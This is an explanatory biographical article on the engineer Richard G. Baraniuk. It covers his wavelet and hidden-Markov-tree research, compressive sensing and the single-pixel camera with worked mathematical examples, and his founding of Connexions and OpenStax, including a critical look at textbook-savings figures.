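# Richard G. Baraniuk: his work from signal processing and compressed sensing to open textbooks and generative AI

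## Education, career at Rice University and honours

Richard G. Baraniuk is an electrical engineer at Rice University in Houston, Texas. His field is signal processing, the mathematics and engineering of recording, cleaning, compressing and interpreting measured data such as sound and images. He was an early contributor to compressive (or compressed) sensing, a way of recovering certain signals from far fewer measurements than they have samples. With his Rice colleague Kevin Kelly, he built a camera with a single light detector. He also founded OpenStax, a nonprofit publisher of free college textbooks. More recently, he has studied deep networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple adjustable operations and fitted to data, and generative models, which produce new images or text resembling their training examples.

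Baraniuk's engineering and textbooks have both reached people outside signal processing. Siemens licensed six of his patents to speed up magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, according to Kurp, in *OpenStax founder Baraniuk wins ‘Nobel Prize of education’*. Rice University estimates, in Rice News' *Richard Baraniuk honored with 2025 IEEE Signal Processing Medal*, that OpenStax books have reached more than 25 million students since 2012. Baraniuk did almost all of this work with students and colleagues.

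### Education and arrival at Rice

Baraniuk grew up in Winnipeg and took a bachelor's degree at the University of Manitoba in 1987, a master's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 1988 and a doctorate under Douglas L. Jones at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 1992. While still an undergraduate, he worked as a research engineer at Omron Tateisi Electronics in Kyoto, and at Illinois he held a joint appointment with a sound-research group. Both jobs are listed in *Richard G. Baraniuk, PhD*, a profile from Houston Methodist, the hospital system whose research institute he joined in 2010. He spent 1992–1993 at the École normale supérieure in Lyon, working with Patrick Flandrin, a French specialist in time-frequency analysis.

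Baraniuk recalls in Kurp's *Former engineering dean Sidney Burrus dies at 86* that he accepted Rice's offer in 1992, when he finished his doctorate, and arrived in 1993. This accounts for the two dates given for his joining Rice: 1992 in the university's announcements, including Rice News' *Richard Baraniuk named to National Academy of Engineering* (2022), and 1993 in *Baraniuk, Richard G* from Illinois ECE, his old department.

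Baraniuk then received early-career awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1994 and the Office of Naval Research in 1995. Some lists swap the years, but Illinois ECE and Houston Methodist both give the order used here, and the NSF grant starts in 1994 in Academic Tree, a database of researchers and their funding.

### Sidney Burrus and the two chairs

Baraniuk has held two named professorships at Rice. The first was the Victor E. Cameron chair, which he held from January 2000, according to Houston Methodist. The second is named after his mentor, Charles Sidney Burrus (1934–2021), who helped make Rice a centre for digital signal processing.

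Burrus earned three degrees at Rice and a doctorate at Stanford, joined the Rice faculty in 1965 and taught the university's first course on digital signal processing in 1968. He and his colleague Tom Parks worked on digital filters and the fast Fourier transform, an efficient procedure for finding which frequencies a signal contains. He later chaired his department and served as dean of engineering. Vetter (2020) noted that he was also an early advocate of technology in teaching.

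Burrus influenced Baraniuk before the two were colleagues. Jones, who had three degrees from Rice, told his departing student that the guidance he gave him at Illinois merely repeated advice from Burrus. Baraniuk told Kurp that when he arrived at Rice, he learned that the way to succeed there was to "be like Sidney."

Rice celebrated the creation of the Burrus chair, funded by Ann and John Doerr, in November 2020. Kurp's obituary of Burrus, who died on 3 April 2021, still calls Baraniuk the Cameron Professor. By the time Baraniuk won that year's Harold W. McGraw, Jr. Prize in Education, both Rice and the University of Pennsylvania Almanac called him the Burrus Professor, so he changed chairs between April and the autumn of 2021. The prize celebration took place on 10 November, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn GSE awards Harold W. McGraw Jr. Prize to four professors* (2021) had announced.

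### Signals, bases, wavelets and sparsity

A signal here is a list of numbers that records a measurement, such as air pressure at successive instants or brightness at successive points of an image. Burrus explained in The Rice Thresher's *Dean Burrus wins award for electrical engineering work* (2008) that to process data, "you have to turn the signal into a string of numbers."

Different sets of numbers can represent the same signal, depending on the basis. A basis is a set of patterns that can be scaled and added together to make any signal of a given length in exactly one way. The amounts of each pattern are the signal's coefficients in that basis. The most obvious basis for a signal of eight numbers has eight patterns, each with a 1 in a different position and 0 everywhere else, so the coefficients are the samples themselves. Another is the Fourier basis, whose patterns are steady waves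 of different frequencies that run the whole length of the signal.

A wavelet is a short, localized wave pattern. A wavelet basis contains stretched and shifted copies of one such pattern, so that wide copies capture slow trends and narrow copies capture abrupt events. The simplest kind, which the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Haar introduced in the early twentieth century, just compares the left half of an interval with the right half. Take the step-shaped signal

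$$(2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 2,\ 10,\ 10,\ 10).$$

In the basis of single samples all eight coefficients are non-zero. The Haar basis for signals of this length has one flat pattern and seven wavelets:

| Pattern | What it measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | overall average | 5 |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | right half against left half | 3 |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | change within the left half | 0 |
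| (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1) | change within the right half | 2 |
| (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | change within the first pair | 0 |
| (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | change within the second pair | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0) | change within the third pair | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1) | change within the fourth pair | 0 |

Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding up the columns gives the signal back exactly. The sixth number, for instance, is 5 + 3 − 2 + 4 = 10. (Engineers usually rescale the patterns to have equal energy, which changes the values of the coefficients but not which of them are zero.)

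Only four of the eight coefficients are non-zero, because a wavelet that lies entirely on a flat stretch measures no change. The saving grows with the signal's length. A signal of 1,024 numbers with a single step needs at most 11 Haar coefficients, one for the average and one for a wavelet at each of ten scales. A signal is sparse in a basis if only a few of its coefficients in that basis, K out of N, are non-zero. Real recordings are rarely exactly sparse, but most of their wavelet coefficients are small enough to drop with little loss of accuracy.

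### Time-frequency analysis

Baraniuk first specialized in which patterns to use to describe signals. A list of samples shows when something happened but not at what pitch, and a Fourier transform shows the pitches but obscures the timing. Time-frequency analysis looks for descriptions that keep some of both, roughly as a musical score does. No description can be exact about both at once, because a very short pattern has no well-defined frequency. Wavelets are one compromise, with precise timing at high frequencies and precise pitch at low ones.

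His NSF project aimed to develop a general theory of signal analysis in alternative coordinate systems, including representations that adapt to the data. Its test signals came from machine monitoring, MRI and dispersive signal processing. In dispersion, different frequencies travel at different speeds, so a sharp pulse arrives spread out as a frequency sweep. Representing the sweep takes many patterns from a fixed grid, but far fewer if the patterns follow the sweep.

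By 2000, Illinois ECE thought Baraniuk "could easily be classed among the top ten researchers" in wavelet theory. This praise comes from an alumni award citation, so it is hardly a neutral ranking, but it shows that he had moved from time-frequency analysis to wavelets by then.

### Hidden Markov trees

Baraniuk's best-known work from his wavelet years is a statistical model, developed with Matthew Crouse and Robert Nowak, that starts from the problem of removing noise. Random noise is spread thinly over all the wavelet coefficients, while a sparse signal is concentrated in a few large ones. One can therefore reduce the noise by transforming the data, shrinking the small coefficients towards zero, keeping the large ones and transforming back. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone had developed this idea into SureShrink, a leading method.

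Methods of this sort processed each coefficient separately, ignoring any information its neighbours carried about it. The two wavelets that cover the halves of a wider wavelet's interval can be called its children. In the table above, the non-zero wavelet coefficients 3, 2 and 4 form a single line from parent to child to grandchild, with each wavelet covering a shorter interval around the jump. In *Signal Estimation Using Wavelet-Markov Models*, Crouse, Baraniuk and Nowak call this tendency of large coefficients to continue from parent to child persistence across scale. They add a second tendency, clustering, which means that large coefficients tend to have large neighbours. Engineers working on image compression had already used both, notably Jerome Shapiro in his "zerotree" coder of 1993. The Rice group added a probability model that could be used for much more than compression.

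The model, called the hidden Markov tree, assigns each coefficient a hidden state, "high" or "low". The coefficient comes from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, with a large variance in the high state and a small variance in the low state. Only the coefficients are observed. The probability that a child's state is high depends on whether its parent's state is high or low. Given the states, the coefficients are independent. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once a parent's state is known, more distant ancestors add no further information about the child's state.

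Expectation maximization estimates the variances and probabilities from the data. It starts with a guess at the parameters, calculates how likely each hidden state is under that guess, re-estimates the parameters from those likelihoods and repeats. It reaches a local best fit, which may not be the best overall. Because a single signal supplies only one example of each coefficient, in practice the method pools coefficients assumed to be statistically alike.

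With the model fitted, and with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate of a clean coefficient from its noisy value $w_i$ is

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \sum_{m} P(S_i = m \mid \text{all the noisy coefficients})\ \frac{\sigma_{i,m}^2}{\sigma_{i,m}^2+\sigma^2}\ w_i ,$$

where $S_i$ is the hidden state, $m$ runs over high and low, and $\sigma_{i,m}^2$ is the variance of the clean coefficient in state $m$. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the two signal variances are 9 and 1/9. The fraction is then 0.9 for high and 0.1 for low. A noisy coefficient of 2 whose relatives are large might have an 80% probability of being high, and the estimate keeps 1.48 of it. If the relatives are small and the probability is only 20%, the same 2 shrinks to 0.52. A method that looks at one coefficient at a time, with the same settings for both, has to treat them identically.

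The conference paper reports one experiment on a 1,024-sample test signal made of flat blocks, in noise spikier than Gaussian. Averaged over 1,000 trials, the mean squared error was 8.0 before processing, 6.3 after SureShrink and 1.9 after the group's method. SureShrink assumes Gaussian noise, so the conditions did not suit it. To isolate the benefit of a better noise model, the group modelled the signal's coefficients as independent, with no tree. The results therefore support careful noise modelling but do not measure how much the tree adds.

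Crouse, Nowak and Baraniuk gave the full account in their 1998 journal article, *Wavelet-based statistical signal processing using hidden Markov models*, which develops algorithms for removing noise and for classifying and detecting signals. The article won a junior paper award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2001. Choi and Baraniuk then applied the tree to images in *Multiscale image segmentation using wavelet-domain hidden Markov models*, dividing a picture into regions of different texture by classifying blocks at several sizes and combining the results. Because training was slow, Romberg, Choi and Baraniuk greatly simplified the model in *Bayesian tree-structured image modeling using wavelet-domain hidden Markov models*.

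A more basic difficulty was that wavelets make images sparse, but less sparse than the geometry of the edges would allow. A jump in a sound recording affects about one Haar wavelet per scale. An edge in a photograph is a curve, and it crosses roughly twice as many wavelets each time their width halves, so the number of large coefficients grows at finer scales. In *A Geometric Hidden Markov Tree Wavelet Model*, Romberg, Wakin, Baraniuk and colleagues acknowledged that wavelet methods had "significant shortcomings in their treatment of edge contours."

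### Honours

The IEEE, the main professional society for electrical engineers, elected Baraniuk a fellow in 2001 for his early research on techniques for "time-frequency and multiscale analysis". The bibliographic database CSAuthors, which reproduces this wording in its entry *Richard G. Baraniuk*, gives the year as 2002, probably because the IEEE elects fellows late in one year and their fellowships start the next January. In 2009 the American Association for the Advancement of Science made him a fellow, a distinction for efforts to advance science or its applications.

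His later honours focus more on compressive sensing and its uses. The National Academy of Inventors, which recognises inventions with a tangible effect on welfare or the economy, named him a fellow in 2016. Rice News (2016) linked the award to new kinds of cameras and medical imaging devices. He held 45 US patents by the time of his 2025 medal. In 2017 the US Department of Defense chose him for a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds basic research. He joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences the same year. The academy's profile, *Richard G. Baraniuk*, places his research between mathematics and engineering and singles out compressive sensing, but also credits him with leading the open education movement.

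The National Academy of Engineering elected Baraniuk in 2022 for the "development and broad dissemination of open educational resources" (teaching materials that anyone may use, copy and adapt free of charge) and for "foundational contributions to compressive sensing." He told Rice News that the university had let him pursue "two very different, almost diametrically opposed career paths" at once, which he thought would have been impossible at most other institutions. He also said he wished Burrus had been there.

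The American Mathematical Society chose him to give its 2023 Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture, which is devoted to the applications of mathematics. In 2025 he received the IEEE Jack S. Kilby Signal Processing Medal, which Burrus had won 16 years earlier, for his work on multiscale and sparse signal processing. Franklin reports in *At Rice, a new tradition puts a spotlight on faculty excellence* that Rice honoured him among its award-winning faculty that October, when he was still the Burrus Professor. He also directs OpenStax and SafeInsights, an NSF-funded infrastructure for education research.

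## Compressive sensing and the single-pixel camera

A digital camera records millions of brightness values and then discards most of that information. To save a picture in JPEG 2000, for instance, it computes all N wavelet coefficients, keeps the K large ones and their positions, and drops the rest. Baraniuk (2007), in *Compressive Sensing*, objected that the camera must take N samples and compute N coefficients even when K is small. This waste matters little with visible light, but it matters much more in a medical scanner, where extra samples take time, or in an infrared camera, where large sensor arrays are expensive. Compressive sensing avoids the waste by taking a number of measurements closer to K than to N.

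### How a few measurements can be enough

Each measurement in compressive sensing is a weighted sum of the whole signal. If x is the signal, written as a column of N numbers, then M measurements give

$$y = \Phi x,$$

where Φ is a table of weights with M rows and N columns, chosen without looking at the signal. When M is smaller than N, infinitely many signals produce the same y, so y alone cannot identify x. Knowing that x is sparse rules out nearly all of them. (If x is sparse in a wavelet basis rather than in its own samples, the same reasoning applies to its coefficients, with Φ multiplied by the basis matrix.)

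A signal of four numbers with a single non-zero value can be recovered from two measurements because it has only two unknowns, the value and its position. If the value is a and its position is j, the measurement rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4) give a and ja. Dividing the second measurement by the first gives the position. Readings of 5 and 15, for example, mean that the third number is 5.

The same rows fail if the signal may have two non-zero values. Both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) give the readings (2, 4), so no algorithm can tell them apart. Their difference, (1, −2, 1, 0), measures as zero. Two signals with K non-zero values each can differ in up to 2K places, so Φ must not map any non-zero signal with 2K or fewer non-zero values to zero. That takes at least 2K measurements. For K = 2 the minimum is four, which is no reduction when N = 4 but could be far fewer than N when N = 1,000,000.

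Real measurements also contain noise, so it is not enough for different signals to give slightly different readings. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\,\|v\|^2 \;\le\; \|\Phi v\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|v\|^2$$

for every v with at most k non-zero values, where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v and δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With k = 2K, the condition covers the difference between any two K-sparse signals. Signals that are far apart then have measurements that are far apart, and a little noise cannot confuse them. A random Φ has this property with high probability if M is at least a constant times K log(N/K).

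### Finding the sparse signal

Even when only one sparse signal fits the measurements, an algorithm still has to find it. Trying every possible set of nonzero positions is impractical because there are more than 10²³ sets for K = 10 and N = 1,024. The classical alternative, least squares, picks the signal that fits the measurements with the smallest sum of squares, which is easy to compute but almost never sparse.

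Minimizing the sum of absolute values works much better. Suppose one measurement says that x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Least squares chooses (0.4, 0.8), because squaring penalizes one large value more than two moderate ones. Minimizing the sum of absolute values gives (0, 1), which contains a zero. The set of signals with a given sum of absolute values has corners on the coordinate axes, where the sparse signals are, while the set with a given sum of squares is round.

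This preference for zeros does not guarantee the right answer. The signal in the last example might have been (2, 0), and in the four-number example the two possible signals both have an absolute sum of 2, so minimizing that sum does not distinguish them. But if Φ satisfies a sufficiently strong restricted isometry property, the signal with the smallest absolute sum is exactly the original sparse signal. Finding it is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, but by Baraniuk's estimate it takes roughly N³ operations, which is a lot for an image.

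### The founders and the Rice group's additions

The founding theory came from Candès, Tao, David Donoho and Justin Romberg, who had already worked with Baraniuk on hidden Markov trees. *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count*, an article in *What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences*, traces the theory to 2004, when Candès was working with radiologists on MRI and reconstructed a test image perfectly from what should have been too little data. His colleagues "thought I was fudging," he recalled. He told Tao about the result while they were dropping their children off at preschool. Tao tried to find a counterexample, failed, and within days was helping him build the theory. Donoho announced similar results the same year. There had been hints since the late 1970s, when seismologists began getting better pictures of underground rock than the sampling rules allowed.

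Baraniuk's contribution to the theory was therefore to simplify and extend it. Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, showed that the property follows from elementary probability and some counting. Start with one fixed signal. A suitably scaled random Φ preserves its squared length on average, and the chance of missing by more than a set fraction shrinks exponentially as M grows. Next, fix the K positions where a signal may be non-zero. Infinitely many signals fit, but a net of at most (12/δ)^K of them comes close to all the others of the same length, so it suffices to check the net. Finally, there are at most (eN/K)^K ways to choose the positions, where e is about 2.718. Adding up the chances of failure gives at most

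$$2\left(\frac{eN}{K}\right)^{K}\left(\frac{12}{\delta}\right)^{K} e^{-cM},$$

where c depends only on δ. The last factor overwhelms the others once M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K).

The first step of this argument also proves the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, an older result about mapping a set of points into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. The link gave researchers in compressive sensing many existing random matrices to use. Baraniuk and colleagues also proved that random weights of +1 and −1 work for signals that are sparse in any fixed basis, which had been known only for weights drawn from a bell curve. This result is useful for hardware because on/off devices are easy to build, and engineers can design them without knowing which basis the software will use later.

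The logarithm in the failure bound comes from the number of ways to choose the positions of the large coefficients. If these coefficients can occur only in certain arrangements, fewer measurements should be enough. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) turned this idea into a general theory. One of its examples is the tree pattern from the hidden Markov work, in which large wavelet coefficients continue from parent to child. There are far fewer connected trees of K coefficients than arbitrary sets of K, so the required number of measurements, M, falls from order K log(N/K) to order K, regardless of the signal's length.

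Existing recovery methods repeatedly refine an estimate and keep its K largest coefficients. The model-based version makes a small change, keeping the best K coefficients that form a tree. The group illustrated it by recovering a piecewise smooth signal of 1,024 samples from 80 measurements. In their second example, J signals have large coefficients in the same positions. The number of measurements needed drops from order JK log(N/K) to order JK + K log(N/K), in effect because the positions have to be found only once. Other groups had already built recovery methods around particular structures, but mostly case by case or without covering signals that are only approximately sparse. The guarantee depends on the signal having the assumed structure, so a signal with scattered coefficients gains nothing from it.

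### The camera

Takhar, Laska and colleagues (2006), a group that included Baraniuk and Kevin Kelly, described a camera that takes such measurements with light. Its key component is a digital micromirror device, a Texas Instruments chip found in projectors and covered with mirrors the size of bacteria. The Rice chip had 1,024 × 768 of them, and each could tilt in one of two directions. Duarte, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *Single-Pixel Imaging via Compressive Sampling*, explain how a picture is made:

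1. A lens focuses the scene onto the mirrors, as an ordinary camera would focus it onto a sensor.
2. A pseudorandom number generator sets each mirror towards a second lens (1) or away from it (0). The pattern is one row of Φ.
3. The second lens gathers the light from all the "1" mirrors onto a single photodiode, whose voltage is the sum of those parts of the image. That is one entry of y.
4. The mirrors change to a new pattern, and the camera repeats the measurement M times.
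5. A computer, which knows all the patterns, searches for a compressible image that fits the voltages.

The group also measured the light with every mirror on and used this reading to subtract the average intensity, so that the 0/1 patterns could serve as the +1/−1 weights used in the theory.

The best-known result is a black-and-white picture of a soccer ball with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, recovered from 1,600 measurements, or 39% of the pixel count. The reconstruction minimized total variation (the sum of brightness changes between neighbouring pixels), which favours images made of smooth patches with sharp edges. A printed letter "R" with 65,536 pixels needed only about 1,300 measurements, or 2%. But a black letter on white paper is about as compressible as a picture can be, so the ball probably gives a better idea of how many measurements a typical picture needs.

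Rice University's announcement, *Rice's single-pixel camera takes high-res images* (2006), promised images equal in quality to those of a one-megapixel camera, but the early pictures were much smaller than one megapixel. The prototype took about five minutes per picture and had photographed only stationary objects. According to the university's *Single-pixel has multiple futures*, computing the image originally took about another eight hours, but Kelly said this had fallen to about 10 seconds on a laptop two years after the camera's introduction.

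Physicists working on "ghost imaging" in the 1990s had already recovered spatial information from correlations between light intensities, and others had used micromirrors to measure N patterns for N pixels. The advance at Rice was to use fewer patterns than pixels.

### Is one pixel worth the wait?

An ordinary sensor collects light at every pixel for the whole exposure, while a single detector has to take its measurements one after another. Physics Today's *A single-pixel camera* (2006) described the trade-off as one between compression and acquisition time. The trade-off seems poor for visible light, because silicon responds to it and manufacturers can put millions of silicon sensors on a cheap chip.

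Duarte and colleagues compared the average squared error caused by the random arrival of photons when each camera has the same total time. Scanning N pixels one by one with a single detector produces N times the error of a full sensor array, which they considered the gold standard. Compressive sensing with M measurements produces at most 3C²M times the array's error, where C is the factor by which reconstruction amplifies noise, roughly 8 to 10 in an earlier empirical study. This bound guarantees that compressive sensing beats scanning only when M is below about N/192, but the bound is loose. In a real test with 128 × 128 pixels and M = N/10, compressive sensing produced clearly lower errors than scanning in the same time.

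Moving scenes were harder to capture than still ones. In *Compressive Imaging for Video Representation and Coding*, Wakin, Laska and colleagues proposed treating successive frames as one three-dimensional signal, since most of a scene changes little from frame to frame. With 50,000 measurements of a 64-frame video, reconstructing the frames jointly cut the mean squared error from 0.82 to 0.24. The video was a simulation of a moving disk, and the test assumed that the scene stood still within each frame.

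The better reply to the objection is to use the camera outside visible light. Kelly estimated that going from visible to infrared raised the price of a sensor array from $100 to $50,000, but the price of a single photodiode only from $1 to $10. A single detector also has an advantage in faint light, because each random pattern sends it about half the light in the scene, N/2 times as much as an average pixel sensor receives. This helps the signal stand out from the detector's own noise. *What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences* pointed out that the cost saving disappears if the device that makes the patterns costs more than the sensors it replaces. In the Rice camera, the mirrors that made the patterns were the most expensive part.

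### Terahertz imaging, FlatCam and MRI

Terahertz radiation, which lies between infrared and microwaves, passes through clothing but not metal, so it could reveal concealed weapons. Micromirrors do not modulate terahertz frequencies well, so Baraniuk, Kelly, Daniel Mittleman and their students replaced them with 600 copper sheets, each with its own random pattern of pinholes. Kelly called the setup a proof of concept that "was a little harder to implement than we thought." Rice University reported that Mittleman was about to test an electronic replacement with 4 × 4 elements, though he wanted 1,000 × 1,000.

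The economic case for using a single detector has also weakened since then, because engineers have built terahertz sensor arrays. *Active Electronic Terahertz Imaging for Industrial Applications* (2026) cites several, including a video camera with about 1,000 pixels made in CMOS, the standard technology for computer chips. That resolution is still coarse, so the single-detector approach is still useful.

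FlatCam removes the lens instead of the sensor array. In *FlatCam*, Asif, Ayremlou and colleagues (2015) placed a patterned mask almost directly on a bare sensor, so that every pixel records a mixture of light from many parts of the scene, which a computer then separates. To keep the computation manageable, they used a separable mask, which lets the computer treat rows and columns separately. For a million-pixel scene and sensor, two tables of a million weights each can replace one table of a trillion. They built visible and infrared prototypes, and Rice News suggested that the design could lead to foldable or even disposable cameras. Like the single-pixel camera, FlatCam measures mixtures of light and computes the image, but its purpose is to make cameras thinner.

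MRI is a more natural fit for compressive sensing. A scanner already measures Fourier coefficients rather than pixels, and taking fewer of them shortens the scan. Siemens Healthineers (2017) announced that US regulators had cleared its compressive sensing technology, first for films of the beating heart. Such a scan took 16 seconds with the patient breathing freely, instead of four minutes with 10 to 14 breath-holds.

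Siemens licensed six Rice patents, which suggests that it valued the group's work but does not make the scanner a Rice invention. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2017) reported that Siemens had developed the algorithm and turned it into a product with research partners. In its account of its inventors, Siemens credits its engineer Michael Zenge with quickly recognizing the potential of compressive sensing for MRI. Candès had been working on MRI when the theory began.

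### From sparsity to learned reconstruction

Photographs are not exactly sparse in any known basis, and this limits the original recovery method. Metzler, Maleki and Baraniuk (2014), in *From Denoising to Compressed Sensing*, noted that many wavelet coefficients of a standard test photograph are far from zero. Rather than design a better model of images, they borrowed the knowledge already built into noise-removal software. At step t, their algorithm computes

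$$x^{t+1} = D(x^t + \Phi^{T} z^t), \qquad z^t = y - \Phi x^t + \text{correction},$$

where x^t is the current image, z^t measures how badly it fits the measurements and D is any suitable denoiser. Adding Φᵀz^t improves the fit but leaves errors in the image. The correction term, borrowed from physics, makes those errors resemble the random noise that denoisers are designed to remove. The denoiser cleans the image, and the cycle repeats.

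With a strong denoiser, the method matched or beat the best recovery algorithms of the time and ran tens of times faster than its competitors. It also led to learned methods, because the denoiser D can be a deep network trained to remove noise. The camera's raw measurements do not depend on the reconstruction method, so new software can produce better images from old recordings.

Researchers now often train a network to convert measurements directly into an image. In *Single Pixel Imaging and Compressive Sensing*, Scheidt (2026) explains that the classical method, which minimizes a sum of absolute values, can take longer than collecting the data, whereas a trained network can produce an image in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In Scheidt's test on a 32 × 32 picture of a dog, the classical method showed the dog's shape once there were about 20% as many measurements as pixels. A network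 with only one linear layer, trained on small photographs, showed the main features at 5% with random patterns.

The advantage of such a simple network must come from what it has learned about typical pictures, and its reconstruction of an untypical one could be misleading. It also needs retraining for each set of patterns and each number of measurements. The denoiser approach is more flexible here because it keeps Φ separate from the knowledge about images. Training can also improve the measurements. *Learning Binary Sampling Patterns for Single-Pixel Imaging using Bilevel Optimisation* (2025) fits the on/off patterns to data instead of drawing them at random.

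Some systems use the measurements without reconstructing an image. Duarte and colleagues had already shown in simulation that a computer could tell a bus, a truck and a tank apart from random measurements, even without knowing where in the frame the vehicle was. *The Lift Spectrum* (2026) studies how robust current learned versions of this "image-free" sensing are.

Single-pixel imaging is now used mostly outside everyday photography, as Baraniuk and Kelly expected. Scheidt lists retinal imaging and focusing light through biological tissue. *Mid-infrared single-pixel imaging at the single-photon level* (2026) applies the technique to extremely faint light. In *Real-Time Single-Pixel Imaging via Exploiting Temporal Mixing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also list X-ray imaging, remote sensing and seeing around corners.

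Speed is still the main difficulty, but the limit is now the detector's electronics, which respond more slowly than the patterns can switch. Each reading therefore contains traces of earlier patterns. Engineers usually buy faster electronics or try to undo the blur. Li and colleagues instead flash known black and white patterns to measure the detector's lag, then include that lag in Φ. Each reading becomes a weighted sum over several patterns, which the reconstruction can handle like any other. They report better images from slower, cheaper electronics than from faster reference equipment.

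## Connexions, OpenStax and the case for free textbooks

In 1999, Baraniuk started Connexions, which later became OpenStax, to replace expensive textbooks. According to OpenStax, he was frustrated by a $300 book that taught the same thing as every other book on the shelf. He wanted course materials to be free for everyone, and to be written and owned by the people who used them.

### What makes a textbook open

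Plenty of teaching material is free to read online, but copyright usually stops a lecturer from rewriting a chapter, translating it or handing out a new version. Open educational resources come with a licence that grants these rights in advance. *Improving K-12 Teachers’ Acceptance of Open Educational Resources by Open Educational Practices* lists five permissions: to retain a copy, reuse all or part of it, revise it, remix it with other material and redistribute the result.

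Connexions used the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which requires only credit, so even a company may sell an adapted version. According to Creative Commons, the organization behind the licence, the early OpenStax books all carried it too. In a joint statement released by the Rebus Community (2016), a group of open-textbook projects called CC BY the most appropriate licence for open textbooks. OpenStax has since moved its library to a stricter licence, CC BY-NC-SA, which forbids commercial use without permission and requires anyone who adapts a book to share the result on the same terms. Little has changed for teachers, but companies now need permission to build products on the books.

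### From modules to whole books

Connexions divided its material into modules, short pages that an instructor could combine into a course or a book. Anyone could contribute a module or edit someone else's. A common markup language let users search and combine pages by different writers, and shared workspaces tracked versions. Many contributors were professors, but a part-time music teacher wrote some of the most popular material.

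This left instructors to find the modules, judge their quality and fill the gaps between them. OpenStax, launched in 2012, offered finished textbooks instead, beginning with *College Physics*. It aimed to cover the 25 college courses with the highest enrolments and reached that goal in 2016. Foundations, including Gates and Hewlett, paid for the work. *The Impact of Open Educational Resources on Various Student Success Metrics* (Colvard, Watson and Park, 2018) compares the process to that of the five big commercial publishers, with academics writing the books and other academics reviewing them. Instructors can still edit the textbooks, but most now use books that selected authors wrote.

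OpenStax retired the Connexions platform in 2020, and the site closed in December 2022. The most likely reason is that textbooks had become OpenStax's main work, and a separate platform for volunteer authors no longer supported that work.

Grants do not cover all of OpenStax's costs, and it also charges for optional extras such as Assignable, a homework platform. Nearly 900 US institutions use Assignable, according to Rice University's *OpenStax surpasses $3B in student savings, grows beyond textbooks*. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objected to such charges when OpenStax temporarily made some homework services free. He wanted OpenStax to "return to its roots" in open online education and saw no need for Rice to make money from the service. Rice says the fees help sustain the nonprofit.

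### Who goes without the book?

The case for free textbooks rests on three premises: prices keep some students from getting the book, a free book reaches those students, and they learn more once they have it.

College textbook prices rose 176.9% between 2000 and 2025, while prices in general rose 92.6%, according to OpenStax. How many students went without textbooks is less clear. The University of Nebraska cites a survey by the Student PIRGs, a network of student advocacy groups, in which 65% of students had skipped buying a textbook because of its cost, but that figure would include a student who skipped only one book in four years.

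Surveys of particular courses give very different results. *Do open educational resources improve student learning?* (Grimaldi, Basu Mallick and colleagues, 2019), which Baraniuk co-wrote, cites three in which 96% to 98% of students had the required books. At Virginia State University, only 47% bought theirs. So the first premise is true, but the number of students it applies to depends heavily on the college.

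Students don't have to pay for a free book, but they may still lack a device or an internet connection to read it. More than 90% of OpenStax's student users were expected to read digitally in 2019, according to Rice University's *More than half of all colleges and 2.94 million students* (2019), and OpenStax sold cheap print copies to the rest. In parts of Nigeria with little internet access, a teacher named Amos and his team distribute the books as PDFs.

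### Counting students and dollars

Published student counts differ mainly because some cover one year and others cover the project's whole history. Baraniuk's speaker profile at OpenEd24, an open-education conference, gives 7 million college and high school students for one school year. Rice University's *OpenStax celebrates 25 years of transforming education* gives 36.7 million in total up to December 2024. InnovationMap, a Houston news site, gives 7.5 million users in formal education, which excludes people studying on their own.

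| Date | Students in one year | Students in total | Total savings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.94 million | – | – | Rice University |
| 2021 | 4.5 million | 14 million since 2012 | $1.2 billion | Kurp |
| 2024 | 7 million | 36.7 million | $2.9 billion | OpenEd24; Rice University |
| October 2025 | – | 43.3 million | nearly $3.4 billion | Rice University |
| 2026 | 5.4 million | 49 million | $3.8 billion | OpenStax |

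When Baraniuk won the Kilby medal in December 2024, Rice put the number of students since 2012 at more than 25 million. That total was probably old, since there had already been 14 million by 2021. The fall from 7 million students a year to 5.4 million could be a real decline or a change in how students were counted. The share of US colleges using the books barely changed, from 72% in October 2025 to 71% in 2026.

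Savings estimates multiply the number of students by an assumed saving per student. OpenStax's 2026 figures work out to about $69 per student per year. At the University of Georgia, where Colvard and colleagues did their study, the estimate was $3.27 million for 35,985 students, or about $91 each. But many students would otherwise have bought a used copy, rented one or gone without. Students who would have gone without gain a book but save nothing, so the argument that free textbooks help learning applies to them and the savings argument doesn't. A total that credits every student with a saving is therefore too high.

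OpenStax also credits itself with lowering the price of other publishers' books. Georgetown University reported federal figures showing that average textbook costs had fallen for the first time in 50 years, and an OpenStax director welcomed the drop as an indirect saving for every student. The economist Mark Perry called it the "Open Textbook Effect". Competition from free books is a plausible cause, but some of the drop came from a change in what students were buying. Rice University itself noted that publishers were cutting prices by replacing printed books with rentals and limited-access digital copies.

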